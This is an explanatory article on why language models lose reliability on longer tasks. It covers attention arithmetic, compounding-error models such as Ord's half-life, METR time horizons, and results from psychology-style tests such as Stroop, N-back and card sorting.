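# Sustained attention and multi-step reliability in frontier language models

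## What attention and reliability mean for a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, do many short tasks well but can fail at longer tasks of the same kind. Researchers who study sustained attention and multi-step reliability try to measure this drop in reliability and find its causes.

The Stroop task, a colour-naming test from psychology, gives a simple case. People see the names of colours printed in ink of another colour, such as the word RED in blue, and have to name the ink colour and ignore the word. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91% on lists of five mismatched words and 15% on lists of forty, according to *AI fails classic attention test*, a news release from PNAS Nexus,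 which later published the study. The lists differed only in length, and the individual words were no harder on the long list than on the short one. People take longer over mismatched words than matching ones, but they stay accurate on long lists.

### How a model reads and writes

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output must all fit in it.

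Most current models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. Its central operation is self-attention, the calculation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, which yields one score per token, and divides the scores by a constant to keep them in a workable range. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

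Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stand for the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. A transformer runs several of these calculations in parallel in each layer, and stacks many layers.

Because the attention weights add up to one, more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose one token carries the instruction and scores 5, while every other token scores 0. The instruction gets about 60% of the weight among 100 other tokens, 13% among 1,000, and 1.5% among 10,000. But if the network has learned to give that token a score of 10, it keeps 69% of the weight even among 10,000 others. So longer text can reduce the weight on an instruction, but the formula does not make that loss inevitable.

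The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Each new token therefore depends only on the tokens before it, including those the model has produced. A mistake stays in the context and can influence everything that follows.

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. Many recent models also produce "thinking", text in which they work through a problem before they answer. They may also have tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A model that acts repeatedly through tools to finish a task is an agent. Most agents follow a loop in which the model writes out some reasoning, takes an action, receives the result, and starts again with that result in its context. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces this loop to a 2023 design called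 ReAct.

Tools can greatly change a model's test score. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports Patel as saying that models which ran code tended to solve the colour-naming task perfectly. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, which was meant to show whether a model could suppress word reading, but the code would help someone who only needs the colours named. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular set of tools and instructions, and may not hold for the same model in another set-up.

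### Two meanings of "attention"

In machine learning, attention is the weighting calculation described above. Psychologists use the word for several human capacities. *The Attention System of the Human Brain* (Petersen and Posner, 2012) divides these among three brain networks. The alerting network keeps a person ready to respond, including through long, dull tasks. The orienting network gives priority to a place or to one of the senses. The executive network is active when, among other things, a person must hold back a dominant response to give a weaker one. For the Stroop task, executive control means the ability to hold to a goal and suppress a conflicting automatic response.

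The shared name "attention" is weak evidence that people and language models share a mechanism. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) reviewed both literatures and found that psychology inspired the machine versions, but that they do not always match what biologists know about attention. Every transformer computes attention weights, whether or not it follows its instructions. Only behavioural tests can show whether it also has something that does the job of executive control.

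People who monitor something for a long time get worse at it. *Beyond detection rate* describes the task that first revealed this, in which people watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements and caught fewer of them as time passed. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but after more than 75 years researchers still disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to the depletion of a limited resource, others to falling motivation or a wandering mind.

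A language model does not tire in this way. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it works, so it applies the same ones to the ten-thousandth token as to the first. The text in its context does change. A fresh run on the same input starts from the same state, however many runs came before it. "Sustained attention" in a model therefore describes how well it keeps performing a task as the work gets longer.

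Some researchers borrow the language of tiredness. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) define "cognitive fatigue" as a decline within a single run. They track it with three measurements at each token: the weight the last layer gives to the original prompt, the distance between the network's internal state and its state at the end of the prompt, and entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and very low entropy tends to go with repetitive text. These measurements don't require anything like weariness in the model, and the human analogy adds nothing to them.

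### Four kinds of length

A task can be "longer" in at least four ways. It can have a longer input, with more tokens for the model to take into account. It can require more steps, such as edits, additions or tool calls. It can involve more turns, or exchanges with the user. It can also take more time overall, usually measured by how long a skilled person would need, because a model's own speed depends on hardware and is a poor guide to how demanding the work is.

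A task can be long by one of these measures and short by another. A question about one clause in a 300-page contract has a very long input but may need only one lookup and one turn. Adding up a thousand two-digit numbers takes 999 additions, although the list fills only a few pages. A traveller who changes a booking over twenty short messages creates many turns but little text. An engineer might spend all day finding a fault in a program and then correct only one line.

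In ordinary use, the number of steps in a task and the length of the input tend to grow together, so their effects are often confused. An agent that takes more steps also collects more tool results, which lengthen its input. If it fails late in the job, the cause might be the number of chances to go wrong, the volume of text, or an especially hard step that only long jobs contain. The Stroop lists have a similar problem, because a forty-word list requires eight times as many namings as a five-word list and also gives the model more input.

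Experimenters avoid this problem by changing one length and holding the others constant. Marwah and colleagues varied only the amount of neutral filler, keeping the question and evidence the same. With 192 tokens of context, the prompt kept a substantial share of attention, but with 1,446 tokens its share was close to zero from the start. This design isolates the effect of input length, but the models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. A low attention weight also doesn't by itself show that the model answered incorrectly.

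Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study that comes closer to practical work. Agents completed 40–50% of short web tasks, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer interaction history. The relevant information was still in the context window. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in unproductive loops, so a larger window would not obviously have helped.

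### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed. It leaves out something users need to know, as two hypothetical models show.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A completes the same 80 tasks and fails the same 20 on every run. Model B has a 20% chance of failing any given task on any run. Both have an expected accuracy of 80%.

Over five runs of each task, Model A succeeds every time on 80 tasks and fails every time on the rest. Model B succeeds every time on only about 33 tasks, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and fails every time on almost none.

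A user can plan around Model A's failures. If all 20 involve scanned tables, for example, the user can learn to send those to a colleague and accept the model's work on everything else. Model B's failures can't be avoided this way, because succeeding at a task yesterday does not make it more likely to succeed at the same task today. The user has to check all 100 results to find the 20 or so that are wrong, and if checking takes as long as doing the work, the model saves no time.

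The comparison assumes that the user can recognise in advance the 20 tasks Model A fails. If those tasks have nothing visible in common, new work of the same kind is as risky with Model A as with Model B. Model B also has the advantage that its errors are random, so repetition helps. Taking a majority vote over three independent runs would raise its accuracy to about 90%, whereas Model A would give the same wrong answers three times. Repetition works better with a checker, meaning anything outside the model's own answer that tests it, such as a test suite, a proof checker, an experiment or a person. But many tasks have no checker that is easy to use, and the errors of real models are seldom fully independent.

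Engineers have long treated reliability as separate from average performance. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define it as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to set four requirements for an agent. It should behave the same way when a task is repeated, cope with small changes such as a reworded instruction, state confidence that indicates when it is likely to fail, and fail in ways that do limited harm. An accuracy score does not measure that harm, because it counts a misplaced comma and a deleted database each as one failed task.

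Reliability in this sense is no substitute for accuracy, since a model that always gave the same wrong answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. How much of each a user needs depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable where nobody does.

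Real models behave partly like Model B. The software usually picks each token partly at random, with the amount of randomness set by a parameter called temperature, and two runs can diverge from the first token that differs. Rabanser and colleagues saw outcomes vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness. They attribute this variation to tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, which depend on factors such as how many other requests a server is handling. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text follows from that choice.

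The whole system can also fail without an obvious fault in any part. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, which the model presents as current and a technician follows. Testing the model alone would not reveal this failure.

### Kinds of evidence, and their dates

Psychological tests and experiments with simple repeated steps or padded inputs can isolate a cause, but they use tasks that hardly anyone needs done. Simulated conversations and agent benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, look more like real work but mix the four lengths together. Reports from laboratories and companies describe actual use but rarely include how often the system ran without incident. As Pan and colleagues point out, calculating a failure rate requires the amount of use as well as the number of failures.

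All of this evidence ages quickly. Patel and colleagues posted their preprint in March 2025, and the journal version came out about fifteen months later. TechRadar noted the controversy over the study's main models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were current when tested but outdated by publication. The journal's release reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but those had successors too, and Rabanser and colleagues were already testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of tasks agents complete successfully half the time had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would more than quadruple in fifteen months.

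A failure in an old model is weak evidence that a new one fails at the same length, though it may still reveal a mechanism worth testing for. Pan and colleagues argue that changing the model, its instructions or its tools can also invalidate earlier evidence of reliability, and that engineers should retest whatever the change affects.

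## The arithmetic of errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are also independent, so that success at one makes success at the next neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right completes it about 90% of the time. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

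Users often need the reverse calculation: how long can a task get before the success rate falls below some required level s? Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

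Each row after the first has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and about ten times the length. When the per-step error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is very close to −e, so the length at 50% success is about 0.69/e, and halving the error rate doubles it. The same gain in percentage points adds far more steps near the top of the scale. Raising per-step success from 50% to 60% extends the length at 50% success from 1 step to about 1.4, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600 steps.

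*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long tasks. For the 50% length to double repeatedly, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. The paper offers this as an illustration, since the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that the model never corrects itself.

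### LeCun's argument that errors doom long answers

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula to argue against the basic design of language models. He took e to be the probability that any one token leads outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded in his slides that autoregressive models, which produce each token from the ones before it, are "doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

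Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens, or roughly fifty words. At 0.1%, it would halve about every 700 tokens.

LeCun was more guarded in an interview the same month, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman asked whether a model might be drawn back to the truth, since its training text presumably contains a lot of it. LeCun answered that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but possible prompts vastly outnumber those in any training set. That is a reason to expect some errors on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't explain why the error rate should be the same at every token or why a model could not recover.

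The algebra is correct, but "doomed" does not follow from it. Any error rate above zero will eventually bring the chance of success close to zero, but what matters in practice is how long an answer can get before that happens. With one fatal error per million tokens, a 100,000-token answer would still be right 90% of the time.

Tokens also differ in how much depends on them. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide them into k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the remaining n − k, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. Each group has its own error rate:

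P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose 9% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others are never wrong. The answer would then be correct about 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

This is still exponential decay, only slower, unless the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suspect that it does, and that it may even stop growing, but nobody had measured k and the two error rates together. In a list of unrelated sums, the number of key tokens grows as fast as the list. The 9% figure also comes from another study, which measured how many tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. A token can be key without depending on distant context, such as a misplaced minus sign in a program.

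Errors may also not be independent. Errors that cluster in a few runs lower the overall success rate less than the same number scattered evenly. For example, if nine runs in ten contain no errors and the model gets 10% of steps wrong in the tenth, the average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of 100-step runs are flawless instead of 37%.

### Adding repair to the formula

The formula also treats every error as final. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a program wrapped around the model could check for errors, go back and try a different continuation. If it catches and repairs a fraction r of errors before they affect later steps, only e(1 − r) of steps do lasting harm:

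P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step. Its chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as reducing the original error rate tenfold without any repair. Repairing half the errors doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate.

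Repair only helps this much if the checker does not also spoil correct steps. If it spoils them at rate f, the effective error rate becomes e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f. In this example, an f of only 0.5% raises the effective rate to about 0.6% and cuts the 50% length from 693 steps to about 116, which removes most of the benefit.

Some errors can be corrected later with no loss but time, as when a programmer notices a bug an hour after writing it. Miranda proposes a model for such cases in which a run is either on track or off track, with some chance at each step of going wrong and some chance of recovering. If those chances are 1% and 10%, the probability of being on track levels off at 10/11, or about 91%, rather than decaying to zero as the run gets longer. The model suits tasks where only the final state counts, such as writing a program that must pass its tests, but not a job like sending a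 thousand invoices, where a later correction can't undo the effects of a wrong one. Miranda sets out how to test this model against the exponential one but reports no results.

Bachmann and Nagarajan raise a different concern, which correcting errors along the way would not resolve. Training usually asks a model to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, and on some tasks this may never produce an accurate predictor. In their example, several paths lead out from a central point in a graph, and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. Choosing the first step requires looking ahead. After that, each point has only one way onward, so during training the model can fit the later tokens by copying the next link, without learning to plan. Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, both failed at this task. The difficulty was in the first choice, not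 in errors building up over the answer. A model that guesses among five paths is right one time in five, however long the paths are.

### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Real work rarely divides into equal steps that anyone can count. The philosopher Toby Ord got round this by using the time a person would need for the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate then falls as radioactivity does:

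P(success on a task of length t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

An agent's half-life, T, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Dividing the task differently doesn't change the risk, so a 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

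Ord fitted this exponential curve to results from the research organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. It fitted about as well as METR's own log-logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison.

Ord's model implies that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). Tasks it completes 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. METR put the 50% length, or half-life, at 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data. From that figure, Ord's model gives 19 minutes for 80% success, compared with METR's estimate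 of 15 minutes, and 51 seconds for 99%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind these data, that task lengths at 80% success were generally four to six times shorter than those at 50%. In Ord's model, they are about three times shorter. The researchers also had too few tasks to measure success rates as high as 95% with confidence, so the 99% figure is an extrapolation. The model's error at 80% suggests that this figure is too generous.

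Human success rates did not fit the curve for a constant failure rate well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. A constant failure rate implies 0.4% at twelve hours. Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the human data might combine people of different ability.

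### Does the failure rate change during a task?

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve. This curve has a second parameter, k, that sets its shape. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, the rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the human figure was 0.37.

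The change matters most at the extremes. For a task four times as long as the half-life, a k of 0.6 gives 20% success instead of 6%, but it also shortens the task length that gives 99% success from one-seventieth of the half-life to less than one-thousandth. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that the 99% lengths are "deeply uncertain".

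A falling curve of this kind can come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, so it doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Average success is 39% on 30-minute tasks and 27% on 60-minute tasks, whereas squaring the 30-minute rate would give 15%. The failure rate seems to decline because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group, even though the rate is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

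*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, as long as tasks differ enough in difficulty. Tasks do seem to differ in difficulty, since Zhao cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

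Repeated runs can distinguish between the explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. In the example above, both happen 27% of the time. If double successes at 30 minutes are more common than single successes at 60, the second half of the longer task must be riskier than the first. Zhao applied this reasoning to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a declining rate. For several of the strongest agents, the results suggested a rising rate, but in the newer release that finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

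Minutes of human time may also be a poor unit for measuring task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 METR tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily, so the risk of failure per minute cannot be constant across the whole range. An agent that goes from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold gains.

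### Uneven steps and errors that breed errors

Differences in difficulty between tasks raise the success rate on long tasks above what the simple formula predicts, but differences between the steps of a single task lower it. Suppose a task has 100 steps, of which 99 each succeed 99.5% of the time and one succeeds half the time. The average success rate per step is 99%, but the whole task succeeds 30% of the time, instead of the 37% expected if every step succeeded 99% of the time. Perfecting the other 99 steps would raise that 30% only to 50%, so effort is better spent on the hard step.

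Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that a model makes more mistakes once its own earlier mistakes are in its context, an effect called self-conditioning. The effect matters less when any error spoils the result, because the run has already failed by the time it begins. It does more harm when errors can be repaired. If it cut the chance of recovery in Miranda's model from 10% to 2% per step, the share of long runs on track would drop from 91% to 67%.

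Making a task longer can make its early steps harder, which undermines the formula more directly. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. The 48-step chains began with the same 24 steps as the shorter ones. If the steps were independent, the added steps could not affect the first 24. But the model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain and only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when Zhao compared 48 steps with 96.

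The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the second half as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short chain. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier agents. Even so, a value of p measured on short tasks may be too high for the same steps in a long one.

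## Attention tests taken from human psychology

Psychologists have developed short tests of how well people control their attention. Each compares scores in an easy condition and one that demands more control, because the difference is more informative than either score alone. Researchers have adapted many of these tests for language models, whose most striking failure has been on the Stroop task.

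### The Stroop task in people

*Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict* describes the three conditions compared in the full task. Besides mismatched words, people see matching words, such as BLUE shown in blue, and neutral items that don't name a colour, such as TABLE or a row of symbols. Response times for neutral items usually fall between those for matching and mismatched words. The interference effect is the extra time people take to respond to mismatched words compared with neutral items, and it measures how much the conflict slows them.

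The usual explanation is that adults have had far more practice reading words than naming ink colours, so reading is automatic and has to be held back. Some of the best evidence that people have a separate capacity for holding back automatic responses comes from brain injuries. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tend to fall back on familiar actions and neglect what they have been told to do, according to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*.

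### Longer lists of coloured words

Patel and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of one to forty words and asked them either to read the words or to name their colours. Dolan reports that some lists had colour words shown in the matching colour, some had mismatched ones and some mixed the two, while others used neutral office words or strings of the letter X. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, word reading stayed nearly perfect, as did colour naming when the words matched their colours.

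Accuracy fell steeply on mismatched lists. The table combines GPT-4o's figures from the journal's release with the twenty-word result from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, and adds the number of correct words each percentage implies.

| Words in the list | GPT-4o's accuracy | Correct words per list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
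| 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held up for longer, but it fell from 76% at twenty words to 24% at forty, or from about 15 correct words to about 10. If Claude had done as well on the first twenty words of the longer list as it did on the shorter list, it would have had at least 15 right, even with every later word wrong. So the extra words must have made the early ones harder, as the extra steps did in Zhao's chains of calculations. Errors that build up over an answer can't explain this, because they would affect only the later words.

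The models did even worse on mixed lists, where accuracy on mismatched words fell to nearly zero, according to PNAS Nexus. Dolan reports 1% for GPT-4o at twenty and forty words and 10% for Claude at forty, probably for these lists. Guessing among five colours would give 20% accuracy, so a score near zero means that the models were consistently reading the words.

People also find some mixtures of matching and mismatched words harder than others. As *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* explains, psychologists make most of the words match when they want the task to demand little control. They use mostly mismatched words to make people prepare for conflict. Mixed lists may be difficult for models for a further reason. Each correct answer to a matching word looks just like an example of reading the word, and models sometimes follow the pattern of earlier answers instead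 of their instructions.

Recognising the test did not help Claude 3.5 Sonnet much. In January 2025 the researchers gave it an image of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, with no instructions. It identified the Stroop task and listed the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right.

In September 2025 the team ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes the paper as finding only "slight" improvements over the earlier models. No one appears to have published a retest of the long lists on models released in 2026.

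### Could the images explain the failure?

An image of forty coloured words is demanding even without any conflict, because the model has to make out small print, tell the colours apart and keep its place in the list. The strings of X controlled for these difficulties. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that each string had as many letters as the colour word it replaced. The models made no mistakes in this condition alone, so they could evidently name the colours of forty items in order.

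The matching lists are a weaker control, because a model that ignores the colours and reads the words gets every answer right. Even on these lists, heise reports a drop in accuracy at forty words.

The X strings do not rule out one explanation based on perception. The part of a model that processes images may pass on a legible word more strongly than its colour, and a string of X has no meaning to compete with the colour. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found interference with just one word in the image. Most of the models answered "What color is the word in this image?" with the colour that the word named. The question is ambiguous, but explicitly telling the models to ignore the word made them less accurate. The paper suggests that mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it. If so, a model's score depends partly on how the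 experimenter phrases the instruction.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a text-only version of the task in which a written label supplied the colour. The models' average accuracy was 93% when word and label matched and 56% when they conflicted. People doing the ordinary task scored 98% and 93%. In the conflicting condition, the models answered with the distracting word 38% of the time and people did so 4% of the time.

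This result shows that conflict can impair a model's performance even when the task has no image or long list. It is weaker evidence of how badly a frontier model would do, because the largest of the 54 models had 141 billion parameters and all but three answered without reasoning first.

### Do transformers lack executive control?

Patel and colleagues concluded that transformers are "fundamentally limited in their capacity for conflict resolution" over long contexts, because their design has no equivalent of executive control. Patel told Dolan that in people, a goal can suppress the automatic response from the outset, which Patel calls a hard constraint. In Patel's account, a transformer's attention can only give the competing information less weight, a soft constraint that weakens as conflict builds up.

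But a soft constraint can be enough in practice, since a network can learn scores that give a distracting token almost no weight. Human control isn't absolute either, since people gave the distracting word on 4% of trials.

The results from the two main models are also evidence against the idea that architecture alone sets the limit. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both use transformer attention, yet at twenty words one scored 22% and the other 76%. Some other difference, perhaps in training data or image processing, has a large effect on where performance breaks down. Showing that the architecture is responsible would require comparing two networks with the same training, one with an added control mechanism and one without. Patel told Dolan that the group has begun to explore how to build such a mechanism.

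Existing models also show some evidence of internal control. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gave 13 open models images of two coloured words. People tend to do better on a mismatched word when the previous one was also mismatched, as if the first conflict had made them more careful, and most of the models showed the same pattern. The study also found features inside one model that responded to conflict. Disabling them increased errors on mismatched words but had little effect on matching ones. These features therefore helped the model deal with conflict, although the test used only two words, a much lighter load than forty.

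"We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," Patel told Dolan, adding that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists. Patel expects such training to produce a skill specific to the task, whereas people have a general form of control that does not depend on heavy training. Researchers could test this prediction by training a model on long Stroop lists and then giving it a different kind of conflict task. If the improvement carried over, the distinction between models and people would be much weaker.

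It is harder to decide whether a model that thinks before answering is still doing the task. Patel treats written reasoning, like running code, as a way of avoiding the task, much as a person might blur their vision to avoid reading the words. The comparison fits code, which turns the image into a colour-measuring problem, better than it fits a model that writes "name the ink, ignore the word" before each answer. People also hold an instruction in mind to keep themselves on task, and a model's thinking may serve the same purpose. Without thinking, the Stroop task measures how well a model resists reading the word when it has to answer at once. That is worth knowing, but most people who use a frontier model for long work will let it think.

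### Working memory and the N-back task

If a model loses track of a task as it gets longer, poor memory is an obvious possible cause. The N-back task tests working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and update it. A person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier, so the letter to compare against changes at each step. In a 2-back task, the final K in K, T, K is a match.

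de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave the task to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. On the 3-back version, the models scored between 67% and 85%, against roughly 75% for people. They were far ahead of people at plain repetition. All six could repeat a list of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. But when the researchers asked for 15 digits in reverse order, accuracy ranged from zero to 83%. The models could copy what was in their context much better than they could rearrange it.

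Attention weights may explain why N-back gets harder for transformers as N grows. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang trained small transformers on the task from scratch. The networks learned to attend to the letter N places back. With larger N, their attention was more spread out and their accuracy was lower. Gong and Zhang propose that the spread causes the errors, but learning the task poorly could cause both.

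Hou and colleagues kept every earlier letter of the N-back test visible in the model's context, so the errors can't come from forgetting in the human sense. The models still reported matches for 33% of ordinary letters that did not match, compared with 7% for people. They also barely distinguished true matches from lures, which are letters that match at the wrong distance. Only the three models that thought before answering did better than people at telling the two apart. Hou and colleagues cite a finding by Hu and Lewis (2025) that some N-back failures come from misunderstanding the task, so a low score may mean that the model was comparing the wrong letters throughout.

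A second task still makes newer models perform worse, even when extra text does not. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 could count a third fewer items when it also had to follow a chain of references, while other material of the same length had no effect.

### Distracting letters and changing rules

De Langis and colleagues added two tests of control, and thinking had very different effects on them. In the flanker task, the model responds to the middle letter of a short string and ignores the letters on either side, which may call for the opposite response. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right on 47% of conflicting strings, and a version trained to think was right on 91%. Thinking raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy from 64% to 98%. These scores with thinking are close to or above human accuracy, which is 93–96%. However, the models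 used hundreds or even thousands of tokens to make a judgement that takes a person less than half a second.

The other test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The model sorts cards by number, colour or shape without knowing which rule applies, and learns after each card only whether it was right. The rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults sort about 77% of cards correctly. Given the same instructions as people, the six models sorted between 12% and 32% correctly. Picking one of the three rules at random for each card would give about 33%.

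The researchers then told the models to keep the same rule after a correct answer and switch to another after an incorrect one. A simple program following that advice would make about two errors after each rule change, since one error reveals the change and each new choice has an even chance of being right. It would sort at least 80% of the cards correctly, but the best of the six models reached 52%. Besides having difficulty working out the hidden rule, the models failed to apply a two-line procedure from one turn to the next.

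Thinking did little to fix this. The thinking version of Llama did no better than the ordinary one. Qwen3-8B did somewhat better than Qwen2-7B under two of three sets of instructions, but it is also a newer model, so thinking may not be the cause. The thinking often reached the 30,000-token limit before producing an answer. In one case Qwen3-8B wrote that its last answer had been correct but that the rule might have changed, although the instructions had told it not to consider this.

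Card sorting takes many turns, whereas the flanker task consists of single questions, but card sorting also requires a model to discover a rule and revise it. Either difference could explain why thinking helped on the flanker task and not on card sorting.

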